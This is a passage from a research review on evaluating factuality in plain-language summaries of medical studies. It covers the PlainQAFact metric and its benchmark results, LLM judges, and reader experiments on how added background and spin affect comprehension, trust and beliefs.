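An error at any step can make the result wrong. One summary of a review about contraception described the contraceptive patch as "a small, thin, adhesive square". The software generated a question about what kind of square it was, retrieved a passage about skin grafts, and gave the answer "Nonstick dressing Petrolatum-infused gauze strip", so a correct and useful description got a low score. Another sentence from the same review said that the researchers looked at how well the methods prevented pregnancy. The abstract uses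 the term "contraceptive effectiveness" for this, but the classifier treated the sentence as an explanation, and the software gave the answer "cycle control".

Some sentences, such as advice, have no factual answer for the software to find. One sentence in a summary about sugary drinks advised government officials, business people and health professionals to work with researchers. PlainQAFact generated the question "What officials…?" and returned a fragment about long-term effects as the answer. It does not handle advice separately, even though advice can be the most consequential addition to a summary.

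### Why one false claim barely moves the score

PlainQAFact combines the two types of sentence in a weighted average:

score = (*s* × *n*ₛ + *e* × *n*ₑ) / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₑ)

Here *s* is the average score of the simplifications and *n*ₛ is their number, while *e* and *n*ₑ are the same for the explanations. Suppose a summary has six simplifications that average 0.80 and three explanations that average 0.70. Its score is:

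(0.80 × 6 + 0.70 × 3) / 9 = 0.77

Now replace one of the explanations with the claim that amlodipine cures high blood pressure for good, and suppose the software correctly gives it only 0.20. The average for explanations falls to 0.53 and the score becomes:

(0.80 × 6 + 0.53 × 3) / 9 = 0.71

The most dangerous sentence in the summary lowered its score by 0.06 points. A summary of nine true sentences that each scored 0.70, perhaps because of unusual wording, would rank below it.

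The weighted formula equals the plain mean of all the sentence scores, because multiplying each average by its number of sentences gives back the sum. Taking the lowest score instead would expose a single false claim, but one bad retrieval would also give a good summary a low score. The individual sentence scores are more useful to an editor than the total, and PlainQAFact keeps its questions and answers for inspection.

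### Results on true and altered summaries

You and Guo had GPT-4o alter every sentence of the 200 Cochrane summaries in PlainFact to create false summaries for testing the metric. They then measured how well each checker separated the altered summaries from the originals. They did the same with 200 summaries from the test set of CELLS, the larger collection that PlainFact comes from. FareBio, the collection of model-written summaries by Fang and colleagues, already contained real errors.

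The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means every true summary scores above every false one.

| Checker | PlainFact | PlainFact, explanations only | CELLS | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
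| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 88.7 | 99.3 | 75.7 |
| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 79.3 | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.3 | 67.0 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | – | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| SummaC | 74.1 | – | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | – | 66.4 | 86.4 |
| DAE | 51.7 | – | 55.0 | 53.4 |

On PlainFact as a whole, PlainQAFact did no better than QAFactEval, which uses no medical references. PlainQAFact should have an advantage on explanations, and it scored four points higher on them, but the difference was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056).

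GPT-4o had the highest AUC on both PlainFact and CELLS. It was also faster than PlainQAFact, taking about 2 seconds per summary compared with 30. But its scores varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points on the explanations compared with 0.1 for PlainQAFact. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1.0 in You and Guo's tests, so some of that variation comes from the setting.

GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage, since it had written the false versions and might recognize its own edits. To check this, You and Guo made false summaries in a different way, by replacing medical terms in the CELLS summaries with related ones from a medical vocabulary. GPT-4o still reached 98.4, while PlainQAFact fell to 90.2 and AlignScore to 75.9, so familiarity with its own edits doesn't explain GPT-4o's lead.

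Retrieval helped most on the sentences it was meant for, those that the classifier labeled as explanations. On these, PlainQAFact reached an AUC of 72.7 with the abstract alone and 81.0 with the textbooks and StatPearls added, a gain of 8.3 points (99% confidence interval 3.7 to 13.0). With those references but no abstract, it reached 75.4. On all sentences, retrieval raised the AUC from 94.3 to 96.4.

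When the software ran without the classifier and retrieved passages for every sentence, the AUC was 93.2, slightly lower than with no retrieval. Extra passages probably give the question-answering model more chances to copy a wrong answer when the right one was already in the abstract.

### The fall on model-written summaries

The AUC of 66.1 on FareBio matters more than the 96.4 for checking a chatbot's summary, because only FareBio contains mistakes that models made on their own. The 99% confidence interval for the FareBio score runs from 48.8 to 82.1, so the result is consistent with anything from random guessing to fairly good performance.

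You and Guo blame much of the fall on FareBio's labels. They have four objections:

- **Restatements:** the labels treat any sentence that can be traced to the source as factual, which could hide errors in restated material.
- **Imbalance:** their version of the collection has 174 factual summaries and only 33 non-factual ones.
- **Agreement:** the doctors' kappa in training was only 0.48, and nobody resolved their disagreements.
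- **Authorship:** models wrote all the summaries, so even sentences labeled as factual may contain mistakes.

The first objection is partly right. The researchers You and Guo reviewed 324 of the sentences and concluded that 42 false ones had been labeled factual and 10 true ones non-factual. But the doctors judged whether each sentence was consistent with the article and highlighted any part that wasn't, rather than accepting every sentence that had a counterpart in the source.

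The other objections are weaker. Imbalance makes an AUC less precise but does not lower it. The doctors' kappa was low, but PlainFact's kappa for external information was even lower. Text written by models is what most people would want to check.

Bad labels also can't easily explain why PlainQAFact scored so far below other checkers that were tested against the same labels: QuestEval, SummaC, QAFactEval, AlignScore and Llama 3.1 all scored between 81 and 87. A more likely explanation is that PlainQAFact's pipeline has several steps that can fail on unfamiliar text. You and Guo traced 57 errors in the 324 sentences to the metric itself, including 15 unanswerable questions and 13 misclassified sentences.

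Numbers caused 16 of those 57 errors. The software tends to extract nouns and skip figures, so it may never generate a question about a number. In one case, a model's summary gave a system's performance as "0.86-0.97 and 0." The final zero is false, apparently because sentence-splitting software cut a decimal in half. PlainQAFact extracted the word "physicians" from the sentence, generated a question about it, found "physicians" in the article and recorded a match. In a trial summary, a blood pressure reduction of 90 mmHg instead of 9 could go undetected in the same way.

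QuestEval's result on FareBio can be consistent with the earlier comparison, where it flagged 97 of every 100 sentences, because AUC depends only on how a checker ranks summaries. A metric can give almost everything a low score and still score the true summaries slightly higher than the false ones, so a high AUC doesn't give an editor a usable cutoff. The labels also differed, since Fang and colleagues counted true additions as unfaithful while You and Guo counted them as factual.

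You and Guo also compared FareBio's true explanations with its non-factual summaries, which comes closest to testing whether software can separate harmless additions from harmful ones. PlainQAFact scored highest, ahead of GPT-4o, but the differences in AUC were not statistically significant. AlignScore scored highest on the summaries from Joseph and colleagues, where one false addition made a whole summary non-factual, but again the difference was not significant.

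### False versions that are too easy

The altered sentences in PlainFact do not look much like the mistakes that models and people make. You and Guo took their rules from APPLS, a test bed for plain-language metrics that Guo, August and colleagues published in 2024. The rules tell GPT-4o to make one of five changes to a sentence:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Swap a number | 59 million infected people become 64 million |
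| Swap a name | SARS-CoV-2 becomes a canine adenovirus |
| Swap a verb for a near-synonym | "killed" becomes "stamped out" |
| Use an opposite or a broader term | "killed" becomes "saved", or "dog" becomes "animal" |
| Negate | "has infected" becomes "hasn't infected" |

Some of these changes are absurd, and others may not be errors. A true sentence about a dog usually stays true when "animal" replaces "dog", but You and Guo count every altered summary as false.

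None of the rules GPT-4o follows to alter facts adds a new claim. A typical unsupported addition joins two real facts with "so", gives a drug a plausible benefit nobody measured, or presents an aim as a finding. To imitate the first kind, GPT-4o would have to write a sentence like "Amlodipine lowered blood pressure, so fewer people had strokes", which contains no swapped name or negation. An AUC of 96.4 shows that PlainQAFact can detect altered facts, but it is weak evidence of how well it would detect invented causes.

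The tests also never required a checker to find one false sentence among eight true ones. In PlainFact and CELLS, GPT-4o altered every sentence of the false summaries. For FareBio, You and Guo report that they gathered the non-factual sentences of each summary into one new text and the factual ones into another. An appendix describes labeling whole summaries instead, but that could not have produced 207 texts from 175 summaries. An average works well when every sentence is false, but much less well when a few false sentences are mixed with true ones, as they are for a real editor.

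### Confirming a fact without confirming the finding

Even with better search tools, retrieval can support a medical claim without showing that the study found it. One false statement about the invented trial is "The study found that amlodipine lowers the risk of stroke in people with high blood pressure." Because the abstract does not mention stroke, PlainQAFact would probably classify the sentence as an explanation and generate the question "What did the study find that amlodipine lowers the risk of?" A textbook passage would supply the answer "stroke", and the false statement would get a high score.

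Something similar happened in an example that You and Guo present as a success. A summary of a Cochrane review on sugary drinks listed limits on the drinks' availability in schools. The software generated the question "Limits to the availability of what in schools?" and found an answer in a retrieved passage about "nutrient-poor or high-sugar goods". The match confirms that researchers somewhere have looked at restricting such foods in schools, but not whether this review covered the measure or what it found.

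The problem affects many sentences, because a large share of PlainFact's elaborative sentences concern the review's own methods or results. PlainQAFact's classifier sorts sentences only by whether their information is in the abstract. A better design would sort them by the kind of claim they make, checking anything presented as a finding against the full paper and using medical references only for general statements.

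### Checkers and judges in 2026

Newer systems mostly replace these chains of small models with a single large one, which breaks the text into short claims and judges each separately. The instructions then decide what happens to a true addition, and researchers have written them in incompatible ways. Three of the examples come from work on clinical notes, where the reference is a patient's record:

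- *AgenticSum* (2026) labels a statement as hallucinated unless the source explicitly supports it.
- *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses three labels (supported, contradicted and not addressed) and tells the judge not to use outside medical knowledge.
- *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) counts unsupported statements and wrong medical facts as errors, but allows general medical knowledge and advice of the kind common in summaries for patients.

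Applied to summaries of the amlodipine trial, and assuming that each judge followed its instructions, these rules and PlainQAFact would give different results:

| Rule | "High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms." | "The study found that amlodipine lowers the risk of stroke." |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit support only | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Three labels | Not addressed | Not addressed |
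| General knowledge allowed | Accepted | Error |
| PlainQAFact | Probably a high score | Probably a high score |

Only the rule that allows general knowledge treats the two sentences differently. It also allows advice, which is riskier in a trial summary than in a hospital letter because a reader may mistake a routine recommendation for the study's conclusion. The three-label prompt helps in a different way, by treating certainty as part of a claim. If the source presents something only as a possibility and the summary states it as fact, the judge has to mark the claim as contradicted. That would catch many cases where a writer changes "may" to "does".

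For summaries of published research, Chan and colleagues kept You and Guo's two types of sentence but used GPT-5.2 as the judge and PubMed as the reference. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has models check single facts against both the abstract and the plain-language summary of a Cochrane review. Including the summary lets the models check more background information, but a mistake the summary's human author added would also count as support.

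*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) still measures the factuality of biomedical lay summaries solely by their consistency with the source text. Factuality makes up only 27% of each summary's overall score, with the rest divided equally between readability and similarity to a reference summary.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* shows how much a checker's access to outside sources can change a comparison between human and model summaries. The researchers ran four claim-level checkers with GPT-5.4 on summaries from five collections, including one of lay summaries of research papers. When the checkers could use only the source paper, the human lay summaries scored 0.689 on average and the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. In the other four collections, the human summaries scored higher than the models' average. When the checkers could also search the web, the human lay summaries' scores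 rose to about the level of the human summaries in the other collections.

The researchers conclude that checking against the source alone had penalized human writers for adding legitimate background. That is plausible, but the human summaries were already public, so a web search could have found the summary itself, or a news story based on it, and used that as evidence. The checkers also accepted support from either the source or the web, so a true claim wrongly attributed to the study could still pass. The checkers report a share or average over all claims, which hides a single false claim, as PlainQAFact's average does.

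More searching can bring in better evidence. The judge in *HalluHard* (2026), a general test of hallucination, uses a model to decide whether it has enough evidence for a claim and searches again if it doesn't. It can also fetch the full text of cited sources, which would allow it to check a detail in a plain-language summary that comes from the paper's methods section but isn't in the abstract.

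Even with good references, current checkers raise many false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that compares each claim in an answer with five short passages from European heart guidelines. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it rejected were real hallucinations, and two independent checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). Experts judged 95% of the claims the system accepted to be clinically correct. The system had to decide whether a passage applied to the same patients, whether different units or wording meant the same thing, and whether an apparent contradiction came only from splitting the answer into claims.

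## What added information does to readers

Annotators and checking software can show that a sentence goes beyond the abstract, but not how it affects readers. An addition may change how well someone understands the study, how far they trust the summary, and what they believe or decide about the treatment. The same addition can help readers in some ways and mislead them in others. The true sentence about amlodipine and stroke, for example, could make a summary clearer and more convincing while giving readers a false idea of what the trial found.

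Hardly anyone seems to have run the most direct experiment, which would give readers two versions of a summary that differ in a single addition. Most researchers have compared whole summaries by different writers, and those who isolated a distortion or an explanation used news stories or a quiz question instead of summaries.

### How well readers understand the study

Three recent studies tested how well lay readers understood summaries by people and by models, with different results. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found that readers understood the human summaries better. Chan and colleagues found better comprehension with summaries that GPT-5.2 had tailored to the reader. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) found no difference.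 Readers in the ChatGPT-4o trial by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues gave their opinion of the summaries but took no test.

| Study | Model's summaries | Human summaries | Readers | Comprehension | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4, from the abstract | Various biomedical journals | 150 | Better with human summaries | Similar |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, after a conversation with the reader | Cochrane | 50 | Better with the model's | Higher for the model's |
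| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT, with human corrections | Cochrane | 453 | Same | Similar trust |
| Ágústsdóttir and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, from the abstract | Cochrane | 13 | Not tested | Higher for the model's |

Guo and colleagues took 50 abstracts with human-written summaries from CELLS and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, each using a different prompt. Four prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one combined all four, and one had no emphasis. Crowd workers without medical training read a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results. They wrote down what they remembered, then compared the summary with the abstract and rated it.

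Readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries than after reading GPT-4's, though they did not remember significantly more. Their ratings showed almost none of this difference. None of GPT-4's versions scored significantly above the human ones on any quality, and only one scored significantly below, for its background information. GPT-4's text also scored as easier to read on readability formulas.

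Guo and colleagues also compared readers' comprehension with their ratings of whether the summary added necessary and relevant background to improve their understanding. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.045 higher accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.078). If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, that is roughly one more correct answer for every seven or eight summaries.

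The researchers present this as evidence that background information helps lay readers. It may, but they found only a correlation, because they did not add or remove any background. Readers gave the rating after answering the questions, and those who had understood the summary would be more inclined to say that its background helped. The other four ratings predicted comprehension almost equally well, with coefficients between 0.037 and 0.048, so all five may partly reflect readers' overall impression of the summary or how carefully they read it. Background also doesn't explain the advantage of the human summaries well, because readers rated it about the same in five of GPT-4's six versions as in the human ones. A high rating also doesn't mean that the background was true.

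Some of the crowd workers were probably not reading closely. In 51% of the responses from self-described experts on the topic, all three answers were wrong. Random guessing would produce that result 42% of the time if each question had four options. The comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries includes these responses, although Guo and colleagues report similar patterns in the one-third of responses that passed stricter checks.

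### Personalized summaries

Chan and colleagues had 50 lay readers read six summaries each, all of different reviews. The first three summaries were Cochrane's own. For each of the other three, the reader first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and the model then wrote a new summary from the abstract and the conversation. Readers answered four questions on each review, chosen by medical annotators, so they could score up to 12 on each set of three.

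Readers scored an average of 9.83 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with Cochrane's, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with the personalized summaries and 13 did worse.

The cause of the gain is unclear. Everyone read Cochrane's summaries first, so practice could have helped with the later ones. Chan and colleagues chose this order because they thought talking to a chatbot might teach skills that carry over to ordinary reading. They found no steady improvement within either half of the study but a jump of 0.70 points at the switch, which fits a real effect of the new format. But the personalized summaries were also shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398), and readers had discussed the abstract with the chatbot before reading them, so some may have learned the answers that way.

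Length could also help explain why Guo and colleagues found the opposite. In both studies, readers did better with the shorter summaries, which were the human-written ones in the first and the personalized ones in the second. A shorter text leaves less to search through for an answer. The models were also about two generations apart, and GPT-4 wrote for a general reader while GPT-5.2 was given its reader's questions. GPT-4o wrote the test questions in one study and Llama-3 wrote them in the other, and these may have favored one version depending on which text the model worked from.

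The trial by Devane and colleagues is the largest and has the tightest design. They randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three Cochrane summaries or three ChatGPT-assisted summaries of the same reviews. Average comprehension scores were 89.0% for Cochrane's and 88.9% for ChatGPT's, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two percentage points. But people had checked the AI drafts before the trial and corrected numerical errors. The result therefore applies only to corrected drafts of three reviews, and the trial did not test how well people would have understood the uncorrected ones.

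### Background that displaces the findings

In the study by Chan and colleagues, five of the 13 readers whose scores fell lost more than one point. The researchers read these people's conversations with the chatbot and found several in which added or irrelevant background came before a wrong answer.

One review found that programs to improve children's diet and physical activity in childcare settings had little or no effect. The chatbot added a plausible description of what such programs often include, which was not in the abstract. The reader then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. The addition was modest and contained no explicit claim that the programs work, but it may have made a benefit seem likely.

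Another reader asked only for definitions of clinical rating scales and types of antidepressant, and the conversation never covered the results. This reader's score fell by three points, with several wrong answers about treatment outcomes and side effects. Nothing suggests that the definitions were false.

The last case was about the cough medicines acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The question was about their safety in children under two, but the chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two, and the reader picked the older group.

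These cases show how an addition could mislead someone, but they are weak evidence that it did. Chan and colleagues already knew whose scores had fallen when they looked for reasons, and they did not look for reasons among readers whose scores rose, who may have received just as much background. The five readers had also averaged 11 out of 12 on Cochrane's summaries, so their scores had much more room to fall than to rise. Also, the additions were in the conversation, not in the summary itself.

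### How trustworthy a summary seems

Readers often like summaries by models at least as much as those by people. In the trial by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o summarized the abstracts of 18 Cochrane reviews. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated these summaries and the published ones without knowing who had written which. On scales from 1 to 10, ChatGPT-4o's summaries had median scores of 9 for information and 10 for readability, while the human ones had 8 for both. The assessors would have submitted 64% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones. They correctly identified ChatGPT-4o as the author in 20% of cases.

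ChatGPT-4o had invented content or changed the meaning in response to early prompts, so the researchers revised the prompt until its output seemed accurate and complete. They left any errors in the summaries used in the trial. In the questionnaire, they did not ask lay readers to look for false statements, and those readers would have had difficulty finding any. The editors' checklist covered items such as the title, the structure and whether the results were summarized sufficiently. A fluent summary with a plausible invented benefit could have scored well on both. The sample of readers was also narrow. The researchers found the laypeople, all native Danish speakers, through personal networks and social media, and the two editors were co-authors of the paper.

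Readers do not always trust clearer text more. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* includes a randomized study in which 61 patients found AI summaries of scan reports easier to understand than the originals but trusted both equally. Devane and colleagues also found nearly equal trust in AI-assisted summaries (3.98) and Cochrane's (3.91). Their readers attributed 55% of the human summaries to AI, so few of them could have reliably told the two kinds apart.

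In the study by Chan and colleagues, readers rated the personalized summaries higher than Cochrane's on all nine qualities. Faithfulness averaged 4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for Cochrane's, and background information averaged 4.19, compared with 3.93. The faithfulness ratings are impressions, since lay readers would have difficulty judging whether a summary matches a technical abstract.

Chan and colleagues found almost no correlation between ratings and comprehension (at most 0.08 in either direction), whereas Guo and colleagues found that all five of their ratings predicted comprehension. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Guo and colleagues analyzed 459 single readings, while Chan and colleagues appear to have compared the overall scores of 50 people. With so few people, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one from about −0.20 to 0.35.

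### Support for personalized explanations

Chan and colleagues also ran a test without readers. Five models wrote summaries with and without a profile of the intended reader, which contained survey answers about age, education, health and familiarity with medical topics. GPT-4o mini split the summaries into single claims and sorted them into restatements and explanations. GPT-5.2 then compared each explanation with five passages from PubMed and scored it 1 if the passages fully supported it, 0.5 if they partly did and 0 if they did not.

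| Model | Explanations, no profile | Explanations, with profile | Restatements, no profile | Restatements, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o | 0.671 | 0.515 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| MedGemma | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.964 | 0.935 |
| Mistral | 0.628 | 0.550 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.919 | 0.865 |

Adding a reader profile lowered support for explanations in every model. Support for restatements, which GPT-5.2 checked against the abstract, fell much less. A profile gives a model more reason to go beyond the abstract, for example by connecting a treatment with the reader's condition.

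A score of 0.509 does not mean that half of the explanations were false, because a claim missing from the five retrieved passages may be in a sixth or may be too obvious for any researcher to write down. For example, "You can take the tablet at home" is unlikely to appear in a PubMed abstract. Personalized explanations are likely to contain such practical remarks and everyday comparisons, so part of the fall may come from the choice of references. Three medical annotators checked a sample of 77 claims, and the judge agreed with their majority on 91%. Careless labeling is therefore an unlikely cause of the fall, but the reliance on five passages remains a limitation.

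The two halves of the study can't be combined to show that readers trust personalized summaries more although the explanations in them are less reliable. The readers saw summaries based on their conversations, while the factuality scores are for summaries based on survey profiles. Nobody reported how well supported the explanations were in the summaries people read.

### Whether readers notice errors

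The closest test of whether laypeople notice errors used answers to medical questions. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them. Four physicians judged the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a random selection of answers without knowing who had written each one.

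| | Doctors' answers | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Readiness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers a little below the high-accuracy ones, but no worse than the doctors'. One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee. Readers who did not already know the answer could not tell from this cautious wording that it was wrong.

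Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate AI advice too much, but they defined "low accuracy" broadly. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so it might have contained no clear mistake. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When the researchers checked for bias, physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while six others who did not know rated them about the same. Readers may therefore have been right to accept some of the "low accuracy" answers.

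Some medical training may not be enough to protect readers from misleading explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them. How confident students were did not reliably indicate whether they were right. If lay readers of summaries react the same way, false explanations could harm them more than true ones help, but diagnosing a patient is a different task from reading about a trial.

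In another randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people used a model to decide what a set of symptoms meant and what to do about them. They identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. The researchers attributed the problem to how people and models interact, and found that standard tests of medical knowledge did not predict it.

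Unlike the people in these studies, readers of a plain-language summary could in principle look up the abstract, but most are reading the summary because the abstract is too hard. Nobody seems to have put false additions into summaries and tested whether lay readers could find them, with or without access to the abstract.

### What readers believe about a treatment

Experiments on news stories give the best evidence that distortions change readers' beliefs. The stories were written by journalists rather than models, but they were distorted in the same ways as the summaries described earlier. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) selected 30 published stories that presented a drug study too favorably and rewrote each one without the spin. They then randomly assigned 900 members of an online community, mostly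 patients, to read either the original or the rewritten version of one story. Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Type of study in the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
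| Later randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These are large effects for one short text. In 26 of the stories, the journalist had extended the results too far, for example from animals to people, much as Llama-2 did with raloxifene. But Boutron and colleagues picked stories because they had a lot of spin, so most summaries would probably shift beliefs less.

The researchers also added cautions to all the rewritten stories. Their standard text for animal and laboratory studies included the statistic that less than 1% of such drugs win approval for use in patients. That statistic is itself an unsupported addition, since it doesn't come from the study in the story, though it tempers readers' hopes. The trials can't separate its effect from the effect of removing the spin. Readers were still not very skeptical, rating the chance of a benefit at 5.8 out of 10 for treatments that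 nobody had yet tested in people.

Spin seems to sway experts less than patients. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with and without spin. Spin raised their rating of the treatment by 0.71 points, less than half the smallest effect on patients. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because the researchers had more experience and because abstracts contain less spin and more data. Spin may affect language models more than either group. It changed the models' ratings more in the study by Yun and colleagues, although that study used different texts.

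These ratings record patients' judgments of drugs with made-up names, not decisions about treatment. Nobody followed the patients to see whether a story changed what they asked their doctor for.

### When a true explanation changes the finding

In *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, Myint, Leek and Jager (2018) came closest to testing a single addition. They used a quiz in an online course on data analysis, which more than 20,000 students took in January 2013. The students read about a made-up study in which researchers took a random sample of people and found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer. Half of the students, chosen at random, read one more sentence, in which the researchers explained the relationship by saying that cigarette smoke contains substances such as arsenic and benzene that make lung cells cancerous.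 The students then had to name the type of analysis.

Roughly 5,000 students chose whether the analysis was inferential (the correct answer), causal, predictive or mechanistic. Of those who weren't given the explanation, 16.6% called the analysis causal, compared with 31.8% of those who were. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the quiz in a later course (14.3% and 34.2%).

The extra sentence is an elaborative explanation, which writers of plain-language summaries often add. It is true, so a fact-checker with a medical textbook would have approved it, and its wording marks it as the researchers' opinion. It still led about one student in seven to misjudge what the study could show, shortly after a lesson on the difference.

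Smoking is an extreme example, because the students already knew that it causes lung cancer. Myint and colleagues expect a smaller effect for less familiar topics. The students were also classifying a study, which differs from forming a belief about their own health.

Some readers will infer a cause even when a summary keeps the abstract's own careful wording. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" took it to mean that X causes Y. When they read the plainer "X is associated with Y", they tended to infer that Y causes X.

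## Ways to limit unsupported additions

Researchers have tried to limit unsupported additions by keeping the rewrite close to the abstract, supplying background from a reference work, giving the model the whole paper, and having a person check the draft. A writer can also keep an addition and mark it as background. None of the researchers who tested these methods counted true and false additions separately, so most of the evidence is indirect.

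### Keeping the rewrite close to the abstract

Restricting a model to rephrasing the sentences it receives leaves little chance for unsupported additions. Bakker, Papandreou-Lazos and Kamps took this approach in *Biomedical Text Simplification Models Trained on Aligned Abstracts and Lay Summaries*, for the 2024 PLABA task. They trained two versions of BART on matching sentences from Cochrane abstracts and plain-language summaries. The sentences came only from the results and conclusions, so the training data included few passages explaining a disease.

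In training, each sentence had a label for the edit it needed: copy, rephrase, split, merge or delete. For PLABA's 400 test abstracts, Bakker and colleagues labeled every sentence "rephrase". One version of the model received only the sentence itself, while the other also received a condensed form of the five sentences on either side.

Both versions changed little, leaving 51% and 44% of sentences unchanged, and added words made up only 2% to 3% of the text. Among 19 systems, the models ranked first for accuracy and completeness but only twelfth overall, because raters found the text hard to read. Even the version with context lowered the reading level only from grade 13.5 to 13.1.

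For one abstract, about vitamin D and depression, both versions kept the term "hazard ratio", which few lay readers would know. The version with context also changed an increased "odds ratio" of depression in cross-sectional studies to an increased "risk". Changing that one term made the claim stronger. Cross-sectional studies measure everything at one time, so they usually can't show whether low vitamin D came before the depression, but "increased risk" suggests that it did.

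Staying close to the abstract also preserves its mistakes, such as the invented trial's claim about ankle swelling.

Users can ask a chatbot not to add anything, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues did not measure the effect of any single instruction in their prompt. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, the summaries overgeneralized more often.

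Examples in the prompt may limit unsupported additions better than instructions do. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation*, Chang, Huang and Chen (2026) added up to five pairs of original and simplified text from PLABA to their prompts. With five examples, Gemini 1.0 Pro's SummaC score for consistency with the source rose from 49.7 to 60.1, but the reading level of its output also rose, from grade 9.4 to grade 12.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini showed smaller changes in the same direction. Correct explanations can lower SummaC scores as well as false claims, so part of the gain may come from the models leaving out definitions.

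### Supplying background from a reference work

When a summary needs explanations, a model can take them from a reference work instead of relying on its training. In *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested this with CELLS, a collection they had built from 62,886 abstracts and summaries in 12 journals.

Two annotators read 250 human-written passages, nearly all from the background part of a summary, and found external information in 62.8% of them. Of the passages with external information, 76.4% contained motivation, such as why a topic matters, 38.2% contained definitions and 10.8% contained examples. A passage could contain more than one kind. For instance, one summary about Zika virus in breast milk opened with a sentence about the outbreak in Brazil four years earlier, which a dictionary would not have supplied.

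Guo and colleagues gave BART outside knowledge in three ways:

- **Medical definitions:** software found medical terms in the abstract and added their definitions from the UMLS, a large medical vocabulary.
- **Wikipedia definitions:** software picked three keywords and added their definitions.
- **Wikipedia passages:** a search model compared the abstract with 21 million passages of 100 words each and retrieved the five closest in meaning.

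The third method combines the passages according to how well they match:

p(*t* | *s*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *s*) × p(*t* | *s*, *z*)

*s* is the source, *t* is the text the model might write, and *z* is a retrieved passage. The first factor is the probability of retrieving the passage for this source, and the second is the probability of the text given the source and the passage. A passage that closely matches the abstract has more influence on the wording.

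BART's explanations became more similar to human-written ones with either kind of Wikipedia material. Those from GPT-4 and Llama-2 became less similar when the researchers added Wikipedia definitions to the prompts. Similarity to a human text is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because a correct explanation can use very different words.

Twelve people without specialist biomedical training also rated explanations of four texts. They generally preferred the models' versions to the experts'. They rated the version with Wikipedia passages well on accuracy and on the relevance of its added information, but found it hard to understand, even though it had scored well on readability formulas. Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieval kept the text factually correct, but four texts and raters who could not easily recognize a medical error are weak evidence for that conclusion.

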